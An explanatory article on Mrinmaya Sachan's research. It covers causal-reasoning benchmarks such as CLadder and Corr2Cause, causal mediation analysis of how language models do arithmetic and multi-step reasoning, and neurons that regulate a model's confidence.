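# Mrinmaya Sachan's research on how language models reason and cooperate

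## Sachan's career and his tests of causal reasoning

Mrinmaya Sachan is a computer scientist at ETH Zurich who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and received an outstanding paper award at the 2015 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). According to *Mrinmaya Sachan*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, one of his funders, he is an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Science, and the Swiss National Science Foundation, ETH Zurich and Haslerstiftung also support his group.

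Sachan's group studies reasoning, causality and education. Its education work includes a 2025 framework by Sachan and Peng Cui, listed in the ACL's archive, for analysing how a model learns from the examples in its prompt. Much of the group's other work uses causal methods, including studies of what happens inside models when they do arithmetic. A separate line of work produced GovSim, a simulation in which model agents share a resource.

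Schmidt Sciences supports Sachan and Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto under its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. Their project will use mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) to find out whether models do well on benchmarks because they have real ability or because they have memorised the test items. The same doubt applies to both of the causal-reasoning tests that Jin led and Sachan co-wrote. Sachan's papers are also where to look for his views on AI risk, but students and collaborators led nearly all of them, so an opinion in a paper belongs to all its authors.

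### Language models and causes

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the position of "it" can receive information about the noun "it" stands for. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at a single position. An activation is the value that any part of the network takes for a particular input.

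Researchers can overwrite a model's activations as well as read them. Overwriting is an intervention, which means setting one variable to a chosen value to see what changes as a result. Interventions give information that correlations don't. For example, pushing a barometer's needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, which shows that low readings don't cause the storms they accompany.

A cause can also affect an outcome by more than one route. Suppose someone starts walking to work instead of driving. The walk burns 300 calories a day, but it also makes the person hungrier, so they eat 200 more calories at lunch. The total effect is a daily deficit of 100 calories. The direct effect is the 300-calorie deficit they would have if they walked but ate the same lunch as before. The indirect effect is the 200-calorie surplus they would have if they drove but ate the larger lunch. Here the two effects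 add up to the total, but they may not when the cause changes how strongly the intermediate factor affects the outcome. Causal mediation analysis separates direct and indirect effects, and it can be applied to the activations of a neural network.

### CLadder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs. The first rung, association, concerns P(Y | X = x), the probability of observing Y among cases where X happens to be x. The second, intervention, concerns P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x and so cuts it off from its usual causes. The third, the counterfactual, concerns what Y would have been if X had been different, given the values X and Y actually took.

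CLadder, which Jin, Sachan and nine others presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, is a program that writes yes-or-no questions on all three rungs. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) divides each item into four parts: a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query about the graph, a causal engine that computes the right answer, and a text template that turns the problem into a short story with numbers. Because the engine supplies the answers, nobody has to mark them by hand. The ten query types range from plain probabilities to direct and indirect effects, and the published test has about 10,000 questions.

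An invented question in the same style shows why the rungs matter. A hospital treats equal numbers of severe and mild cases and gives a drug mostly to the severe ones.

| Patients | Given the drug | Recover with it | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (50%) | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Mild (50%) | 20% | 90% | 80% |

Among patients who got the drug, four in five are severe cases, so 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% recover. Among those who didn't, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72% recover. On the first rung, then, the drug goes with a recovery rate 14 points lower. To get to the second rung one has to weight severe and mild cases by their share of all patients, whoever got the drug:

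P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

Giving everyone the drug would raise recovery by 10 points. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome, and it had made the drug appear to lower recovery. A third-rung question would be what share of the patients who took the drug would have recovered without it. The answer is 48% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80%), compared with the 58% who did recover.

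The CLadder team also wrote CausalCoT, a prompt to lead a model through such a calculation (CoT stands for chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its steps). *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) describes four steps: identify the causal graph, identify the query type, find the variables to adjust for, and compute the answer. In the hospital example, the model would draw arrows from severity to drug and recovery, and from drug to recovery. It would then recognise a question about an average treatment effect, adjust for severity, and get 70 − 60 = 10, so the answer is yes.

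In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62% of CLadder questions correctly and Meta's first LLaMA answered 44%, compared with 50% for guessing. The team concluded that models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) quote this line in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* and note that later papers drew much stronger conclusions from the same test.

CausalCoT does not suit small models. When Yu and Zhou tried it on five models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on second-rung questions fell to 31%, from 63% with a bare question. The prompt seems to have disrupted the answer format more than the reasoning, since almost half of the responses contained no yes or no that a program could read. Among the rest, roughly six in ten were right, about the same as with the bare question.

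Exact matching can also reject a correct formula because it is written differently from the reference. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-authored by Sachan and Jin, introduces a checker for the causal expressions that models write on the way to an answer. The checker rewrites a model's expression step by step, using ordinary probability and Pearl's three rules of do-calculus. Those rules allow it to drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome, exchange an intervention for an observation when no confounding makes them differ, and drop an intervention that cannot affect the outcome. If the search reaches the reference formula, the two expressions are equivalent. On CLadder, exact matching accepted 58% of Mistral-7B's expressions, while the checker accepted 94%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure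 rose from 57% to 73%, but for two instruction-tuned models it rose by only 2 and 4 points. The derivation is reliable only if the causal graph it uses is correct, and a model may have supplied that graph itself.

### Corr2Cause

CLadder gives the model a causal graph. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite skill, inferring causes from correlations. Their benchmark, Corr2Cause, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. Its problems use letters for variables and contain no stories or numbers.

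If A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A is independent of C given B, the causal graph could be A → B → C, A ← B ← C, or A ← B → C. The claim "A directly causes B" is true only in the first graph, so the correct label is "invalid". If instead the two correlations remain but A is independent of C until B is known, and dependent on it afterward, only A → B ← C fits, and the claim is valid.

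Jin and colleagues used a program to generate every causal graph with two to six variables, 6,325 in total after removing duplicates. They worked out which variables are independent of each other in each graph, then sorted the graphs into 2,376 groups with identical patterns of independence. For each pair of variables, they wrote six kinds of claim: that the first directly causes the second, that it does so indirectly, the same two claims in reverse, that the pair has a common cause, and that it has a common effect. A claim counts as valid only if it is true in every graph in the group. The dataset has 207,972 items, of which 18.6% are valid, and the premises average 424 tokens. The method assumes that there are no hidden variables.

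Because so few items are valid, a model that always answered "invalid" would be right about 85% of the time. The main score is therefore F1, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct with the share of valid claims that it identifies. Random guessing scores 20.4. Of the 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested, BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored highest at 33.4. GPT-4 scored 29.1, less than three points above GPT-3 Curie, which scored 26.4 by answering "valid" to everything.

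Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, seemed to fix the problem, raising RoBERTa-Large MNLI's score to 94.7. The team then made two changes to the test without changing its logic. When they reworded the claims, RoBERTa's score fell to 55.5. When they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B, C became Z, Y, X, RoBERTa scored 67.9 and GPT2-Large fell from 94.3 to 32.0. Renaming variables would not affect a model that had learned to reason from independence to causes, so these models had mostly learned surface patterns in the training data.

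### Where current models stand

Newer models do far better on Corr2Cause without fine-tuning. The first gains came from prompts based on the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for causal discovery. It links every pair of variables, deletes a link wherever the premise states an independence, fixes the arrows that must meet head to head, and then works out which other arrows follow. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) gave five models these steps as a series of subquestions in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*. Performance rose and held up under new names and new wording, which had caused the fine-tuned models to fail.

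Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, put the whole algorithm into one prompt and got an F1 of 66.3 from OpenAI's o3-mini and 64.6 from DeepSeek-R1. Splitting it into four prompts, with a program passing results between them, raised the scores to 83.8 and 79.8. The models were nearly perfect in the early stages, and most of the remaining errors came at the end, when they had to judge the claim against the finished graph. Both set-ups tell the model which procedure to use, so they measure whether it can carry out causal discovery more than whether it would think to do so. Since o3-mini dates from early 2025, today's strongest models would probably score at least 83.8.

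Small open models have improved much less. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report Corr2Cause scores between 22 and 35 for five Qwen and Olmo models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. These are probably F1 scores, since a model that always answered "invalid" would have high accuracy. Training on 66,603 causal problems of their own, none from Corr2Cause, raised the smallest model's score from 32 to 48.

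Models now score so high on CLadder that researchers disagree about what the scores mean. Clarke and colleagues used the original program to generate 9,866 new questions, then tested a series of OpenAI models on them and on CounterBench, a similar test from another group. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, on surface features such as the question's length, the first two probabilities in it, and the presence of words like "decrease".

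| System | CLadder | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.5% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 79.1% |

The forest has no model of causes, but it beats GPT-5.5 run without reasoning because many CLadder questions have a shortcut. Yu and Zhou reprint one in which the chance of a ringing alarm is 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and the task is to say whether drinking coffee will increase that chance. This is formally a second-rung question, but comparing the two numbers is enough to answer it. Dai and colleagues explain that observing and intervening give the same result if nothing connects treatment and outcome once the arrows leaving the treatment are deleted. The hospital question fails this check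 because severity still links the drug to recovery, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Clarke and colleagues think that current models have picked up such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. Fine-tuning shows how easily that could happen. After training on 2,000 examples, four open models that had scored between 52% and 64% scored above 80%, and the 3-billion-parameter model improved about as fast as the one ten times its size. Deleting the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions lowered the scores of five leading models by at most 4.2 points. They still scored well above chance when all the probabilities were removed. In one case, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when the word "hard" was removed from "hard-working".

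This is strong evidence that a high CLadder score doesn't establish causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models can't reason causally at all. Switching on reasoning raises GPT-5.2's score from 76% to 92% with the same training data, and comparing two numbers shouldn't need the extra reasoning. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest is at chance (49%) while GPT-5.5 with reasoning gets 94%, so the model isn't using the forest's features there. Some questions can also be answered without numbers. For example, if two variables share only a common effect, a sound reasoner can see from the graph alone that neither influences the other.

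Clarke and colleagues report a CounterBench score of 50% for Olmo-3.1-32B, while Dai and colleagues report 68% for the same model and also for Qwen3-4B, which is far smaller than GPT-5.5. The two teams' CLadder scores for Olmo differ by 14 points. Clarke and colleagues asked the commercial models for one-word answers on CounterBench, which may account for part of the gap, though it's hard to see why a reasoning model would then score exactly at chance. The claim that CLadder skill transfers nowhere is shaky until someone reconciles the two sets of results. Dai and colleagues also checked 50 CLadder questions by hand and found 8 with missing information, an ambiguous query or a wrong answer.

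A separate dispute is whether models rely on familiar words. Yu and Zhou replaced variable names with placeholders such as X1 but kept the numbers. Average accuracy on second-rung questions fell from 62% to 54% for the five small models and from 64% to 57% for nine large open ones. The drop was largest on stories with a well-known moral, at 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 3 points overall. Garbled text may explain part of the drop, because in the coffee question the placeholder replaced "drinking" but not "drink", which breaks the link between the data and the query. On CLadder's own version of this test, the effect has nearly disappeared for frontier models. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scores 94% on the questions with nonsense words, within a point of its score on ordinary ones.

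Newer tests use working analysts' tasks instead of yes-or-no puzzles, so a shortcut learned from CLadder would be of little use. *CausalDS* (July 2026) tests causal reasoning in data-science agents. GPT-6 had the highest pass rate, at 96% (interval 84% to 99%), followed by Gemini at 79%.

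## How models do arithmetic and multi-step reasoning

The wording effects that hurt models' performance on causal questions also occur in school arithmetic. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) measured these effects in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* by treating a word problem as a causal graph. Sachan co-wrote the paper, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2023.

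### Word problems as causal graphs

One of the problems is roughly this: Mark has 12 trees in his backyard and plants 13 more, so how many will he have? It contains numbers (12 and 13), an operation (addition) and wording (Mark, the trees, the backyard). The numbers and the operation determine the correct answer, 25. A sound solver's response depends on the problem only through that answer. A language model's response may also be influenced directly by the wording or by the numbers, for instance because 100 is common in its training data.

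Changing the numbers in the problem separates these routes. If they become 12 and 20, the model's response should change to 32, and a model that reacts strongly to such changes is sensitive to the right answer. If they become 10 and 15, the answer is still 25, so any change in the response is a direct effect of the numbers, which should be small in a robust model. Replacing the story about Mark's trees with another addition story tests the effect of wording in the same way. A good model needs both sensitivity and robustness, because a model that gave the same answer to every problem would be robust but not sensitive.

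Stolfo and colleagues filled 437 two-number templates with integers up to 300 and tested thirteen GPT-type models. Among the models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), larger ones were more sensitive but not reliably more robust. The total effect of the numbers on the model's confidence was 30 times the direct effect in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 1,000 times in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Yet each model's top-ranked answer changed almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed.

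The largest GPT-3 models did much better on both counts. When new numbers didn't change the correct answer, Davinci-003 changed its answer in 17% of cases, but on problems with three numbers it did so in 87%.

It's hard to say whether size or training made the difference. In Meta's LLaMA family, the gap between total and direct effects widened as the models grew. But the gap was 9.0 points for LLaMA 7B and 5.2 for GPT-NeoX, a model almost three times its size. Instruction tuning raised LLaMA 7B's gap only to 9.5. OpenAI had not published enough about Davinci's training to determine whether size or training was responsible.

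Today's models handle sums like Mark's easily, but rewording can still lower their accuracy on much harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved one olympiad geometry problem every time in its original wording and 60% of the time after a rephrasing. On another problem, typos cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

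### Tracing a sum through GPT-J

Tests like these compare inputs with outputs and leave the steps between them unexplained. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced those steps with causal mediation analysis, treating parts of the network as the intermediate variables. Their main model was GPT-J, which got 68% of their two-number questions right. The procedure has four steps:

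1. Choose two questions that differ only in their numbers, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", with answer r = 18, and "What is the sum of 5 and 4?", with answer r′ = 9.
2. Run the model on the first question and store the output of every attention block and MLP at every token.
3. Run it on the second question, but overwrite one component's output at one token with the value stored from the first.
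4. Measure how far probability has shifted from r′ to r.

The score for a component z is its indirect effect:

IE(z) = ½ × [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

P is a probability when the model runs normally on the second question, and P\* is that probability after the overwrite. If P(r) rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and P(r′) falls from 0.40 to 0.20, the first term is 0.04/0.01 = 4, the second is 0.20/0.20 = 1, and the indirect effect is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

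Because the formula uses ratios, a rise in the probability of r from 0.0001 to 0.001 would greatly affect the score, even though the model would still almost never answer r. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also checked when an overwrite changed the answer GPT-J ranked first. The top answer changed to the desired one most often at layers 19 and 20, which is consistent with the scores.

Scores were high for the first-layer MLP at the number tokens, as expected, since those tokens differ between the two questions. They were also high at the last token of the question, for attention in layers 11 to 18 and for the MLPs around layer 20. This suggests that early MLPs process the numbers, attention carries the information to the end of the question, and late MLPs turn it into an answer. Changing the operation instead of the numbers, for example from "sum" to "product", gave a similar pattern.

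But a late MLP could score highly just by passing on the numbers in the question. To rule this out, the team chose pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Overwriting a component that carries the numbers in the question should still disturb the model, while overwriting one that carries the result should have little effect, because the result is 32 either way.

They summarised the outcome as relative importance, which is the sum of log(IE + 1) over the last-token MLPs in the second half of the network, divided by the same sum over all MLPs. In GPT-J, the late MLPs' share fell from 40.2% to 4.4% when the answers matched. The attention layers with the largest effect stayed much the same, as one would expect if they carry the numbers.

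| Model and task | Share when answers differ | Share when answers match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers, after fine-tuning | 24.7% | 13.6% |

The shares are a fairer comparison than the raw effects because, when r and r′ are the same number, the two terms of the formula have opposite signs, so every component scores lower. For instance, halving the probability of a shared answer gives only (−0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25. But the formula alone wouldn't explain why the strongest last-token MLPs moved from layers 19–20 to layers 14–18. That shift also suggests that layers 19 and 20 hold the result.

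Two other tasks tested whether the late MLPs are specific to arithmetic. In one, GPT-J was given the counts of two kinds of object and had to repeat one of them. The late MLPs accounted for 8.7% of the effect, so producing a number doesn't by itself engage them as much as arithmetic does. In the other, the model had to complete facts, such as naming the country whose capital is Paris. The late MLPs accounted for 4.2% of the effect, and most of it came from early MLPs at the tokens that name the subject.

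The team then scored each of the 4,096 output dimensions of the layer-19 MLP, which they call neurons, and compared the top 400 for each task. Two random sets of 400 would share 9.8% of their neurons. The sets for arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared 50%. The sets for arithmetic and number retrieval shared 22% or 23%, while those for arithmetic and facts shared 9% to 10%, about the same as chance. The comparison doesn't account for how strongly each neuron acts, but it suggests that the layer performs different computations for different tasks.

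Before fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B answered 0.9% of three-number questions correctly, and its late MLPs contributed little. After fine-tuning on up to 1,000 sets of numbers for each of 29 question types, it answered 39.7% correctly, and the late MLPs' share of the effect nearly doubled. In the control, where the paired questions had the same answer, that share fell by only about half, a less clear result than for two-number questions. This may be because the model still got about 60% of the questions wrong and had not developed clearly separate roles for its components.

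### How the late layers produce an answer

This study found where the models do the calculation but did not explain how they do it. It treated each attention block as a unit, although a block contains many heads that may do different jobs. It also covered small models and simple sums, which the models answered without writing out their steps.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, again including Belinkov, studied what method models use to do arithmetic. They applied the same measure of effect to GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They confirmed that information moves from the numbers to the last token, and found that only a few attention heads matter. Each of these heads copies information from one position, a number or the operator, to the end of the sum. In Llama 3 8B, a simple classifier could read the answer from the last token's activations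 only at layer 16 of 32 and later.

About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the late MLPs were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these neurons each follow a simple rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities) of answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range.

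Several rules together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose that for 226 − 68 one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers ending in 8, and a third boosts answers from 155 to 165. Only 158 gets all three boosts. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It is neither the column subtraction that children learn nor a stored table of every sum.

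To test the idea, they removed neurons by setting their activations to zero. Accuracy started at 95%. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 points on sums that fit the rule, and by less on sums that didn't. Other rules may still support the right answer, which would explain the remaining accuracy. Removing neurons of several types that fit a particular sum lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons that didn't fit it.

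The account also partly explains the model's errors. Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons than sums it got right, but those neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly.

Nikankin and colleagues defined the rules themselves after looking at activation patterns, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise. The models they studied represent a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that uses a separate token for each digit could more easily use a digit-by-digit method.

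Similar rules appear in a larger commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing its MLPs with a network of 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. A review of the paper describes a feature that responds when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5, which is one entry in a table of final digits. This fits the account that models do arithmetic with many partial rules, though Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

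### Reading a reasoning tree from attention

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) points out that most studies of arithmetic inside models, including the one by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, cover a single step. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023), Hou, Li and colleagues, including Stolfo and Sachan, looked for several steps at once.

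Given the statements "Anne is kind," "Kind people are green," and "Bob is round," a reasoner needs only the first two to decide whether Anne is green. Hou and colleagues represent this reasoning as a tree, with the fact about Anne at height 0 and the rule about kind people at height 1. They use a method called MechanisticProbe to try to recover the tree from the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones.

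The probe measures how strongly the end of the prompt attends to each statement at each layer, averaged over attention heads. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by its similarity to known ones, then makes two judgements. It decides whether a statement belongs in the tree and, if so, at what height. Hou and colleagues chose a simple classifier so that the probe couldn't learn to solve the problem by itself. They also corrected each F1 score for what the same probe gets from an untrained network:

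S = (F1 of the model − F1 of the untrained network) / (1 − F1 of the untrained network)

Zero means the model's attention is no more informative than an untrained network's, and 1 (written below as 100) means the probe makes no errors.

The simplest task was to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, where the useful items are the k smallest. GPT-2 models fine-tuned on this task, one for each k up to 8, were at least 91% accurate. The probe scored 77 to 94 on identifying the useful numbers and 88 to 98 on placing them in the tree. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 couldn't do the task, and no probe score exceeded 26. In the fine-tuned models, the probe could identify the k smallest numbers in the lower layers, but could identify the k-th only from about layer 10 of 12.

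The results for LLaMA 7B, with four worked examples in its prompt, were more mixed. On ProofWriter, a set of small logic puzzles like the one about Anne, the score for finding useful statements fell from 45 to 9 as the number of statements rose from 4 to 24. The score for placing them in the tree stayed between 78 and 93. On school science questions with annotated reasoning, the scores were about 97 for finding the statements and 53 to 62 for placing them, yet the model answered only 56% of the questions correctly.

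These results show that a probe score is a poor measure of reasoning. On logic puzzles with 24 statements, LLaMA was right 86% of the time, although the probe could barely tell which statements the answer depended on. A high score can also mislead, since a network can contain information that it never uses.

Hou and colleagues therefore ran a causal check on GPT-2 by removing some of its attention heads. Removing 10% of the heads that focus on numbers of a particular rank hurt accuracy badly, while removing 40% of the heads that focus on particular positions in the list made little difference. This is good evidence that GPT-2 depends on the attention that the probe reads, but weaker evidence that it works through the tree in order.

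For LLaMA, the evidence is only correlational. Across random samples of puzzles, accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the score for placing statements in the tree and at 0.27 with the score for finding them. LLaMA was also more robust to a corrupted irrelevant statement when the placement score was high.

If that link held generally, researchers could use a model's internals to predict which of its correct answers are fragile. Early results on hard mathematics are modest. Štefánik and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to predict whether the model would still solve a problem correctly after the problem was changed. The classifier was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence as it wrote out its reasoning did better, at 69%.

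### Sub-answers with and without written steps

Later experiments give stronger causal evidence that models can reason through more than one step without writing the steps down. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas active between those for Dallas and those for Austin. After they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct association from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

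In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters process the parts of a logic problem in a particular order. Each problem stated some facts and asked for the truth value of a logical expression, and the model had to answer immediately. Ablating the facts did the most harm in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. The order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt, so it doesn't just follow the order of the text.

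Chen and colleagues analysed only problems that a model got right in both the original version and an altered version with the opposite answer. Llama and Mistral did this on 35% to 40% of the problems. Guessing alone would give 25%, so many of those cases may be luck. The Qwen results are more reliable, since Qwen got both versions right on about 76% of the problems when the facts came first.

When a model does write out its steps, it may work out the answer as it writes, or it may already have the answer before it starts. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this with problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. They trained probes to read the values of A and B from the model's activations at each token. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the probes' accuracy was 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. Once it was writing, their accuracy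 reached 100% for B and 97.4% for A.

An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), found nearly the opposite for B. Its probes read B correctly 99.7% of the time before the model wrote anything, and the team concluded that models solve one-step sums in advance. The result probably changed because the 2026 version ensured that no sum appeared in both the training and the test problems for the probes. A probe that has seen 2 + 3 in training can learn to output 5 whenever those numbers are present, whether or not the model has added them. Still, the 2026 version's 50.5% is far better than guessing among ten digits, so the model may do some of the arithmetic early.

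Experiments that overwrite activations support the newer conclusion. With the written steps held fixed, replacing activations from the original question had little effect on Qwen's final answer, but replacing those from the later written steps often changed it. A result in the earlier version also fits this conclusion. Changing the activations for B in the question always changed the final answer when the model could then write its own steps, but never when it had to keep the original steps. In these problems, the question affects the answer through the written steps.

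The problems use single-digit numbers and the models solve nearly all of them, so the finding may not apply to questions that a model could answer without working through steps. Kudo and colleagues note that in other studies, which used questions answerable from general knowledge, probes could predict the final answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

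## How models regulate confidence, and what dense latents represent

The arithmetic studies traced how a model arrives at its top-ranked token. Stolfo, Sachan and others have also studied what determines that token's probability, which is one measure of the model's confidence. It depends partly on the last steps of the network, which convert the residual stream into probabilities.

### From the residual stream to probabilities

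After the last layer, the vector at the current token goes through layer normalization. This step subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Once the mean is zero, the standard deviation is proportional to the vector's length, so the step divides longer vectors by a larger number. LLaMA models skip the subtraction but still divide by a number that grows with the vector's length.

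The unembedding matrix then turns the normalized vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, so in GPT-2 Small, 768 numbers become 50,257 logits. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Shrinking all the logits by the same factor makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

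H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example, it rises from 0.44 to 0.83, calculated with natural logarithms.

### Entropy neurons

A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP. It adds a fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Earlier researchers had noticed a few neurons in GPT-2's final layer with very large output weights and hardly any direct effect on the logits. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons probably did something useful. Wes Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons after finding that increasing their activation changed the output's entropy more than increasing the activation of other neurons did.

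Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these neurons have that effect. The paper appeared at NeurIPS. According to its contribution statement, Stolfo and Ben Wu led the project and ran the experiments, Neel Nanda supervised, and Sachan gave input on the experiments' design and the presentation of the results. The mechanism has four steps:

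1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream, in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores.
2. The residual vector becomes longer.
3. Layer normalization divides by a larger number, which shrinks everything else in the vector.
4. The logits shrink, and entropy rises.

For example, suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 1, and the neuron adds 1.73 at right angles to it. The total length is √(1² + 1.73²) ≈ 2, so normalization halves that part, and logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0.

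The evidence for the first step comes from the singular values of the unembedding matrix, which measure how strongly it amplifies each of 768 perpendicular directions. Stolfo and colleagues found that when these values are sorted from largest to smallest for GPT-2 Small, they drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755. The team calls the remaining dozen or so directions an effective null space because changes along them barely move the logits. All six entropy neurons the team selected write almost exclusively to this space.

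To test the role of normalization, the team fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. They then repeated the test with the divisor frozen at its original value, another use of causal mediation analysis, with the divisor as the intermediate variable. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

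Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in two sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Normalization explained about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The team suspects that differences in training explain the gap, and one candidate is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The ten or so smallest singular values were much lower in a version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout than in an otherwise identical version trained without it.

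These neurons can limit the loss from a confident mistake. Neuron 11.2378 (layer 11, index 2378) in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very high losses when it is confidently wrong. In one example, a web page misspelled "mesotherapy" as "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", GPT-2 gave high probability to "otherapy", which was not the next token, and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

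The effect of neuron 11.2378 is easier to see on repeated text, because a model can predict the second copy with great confidence. The team gave GPT-2 prompts that each contained a 100-token passage twice. The model's loss and entropy fell during the second copy, while the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The team then stopped each neuron from rising above its average activation in the first copy. For 11.2378, this cut entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Two of the other neurons had a slight effect in the opposite direction.

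At least part of the signal that activates neuron 11.2378 comes from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. When the team forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token of the prompt, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level in the first copy.

### Token frequency neurons

When the context gives a model little information about the next token, the model can still use how common each token is. Stolfo and colleagues found that when Pythia 410M's entropy was high, its output distribution tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies in its training data. They then looked for neurons that directly affect how close the two distributions are.

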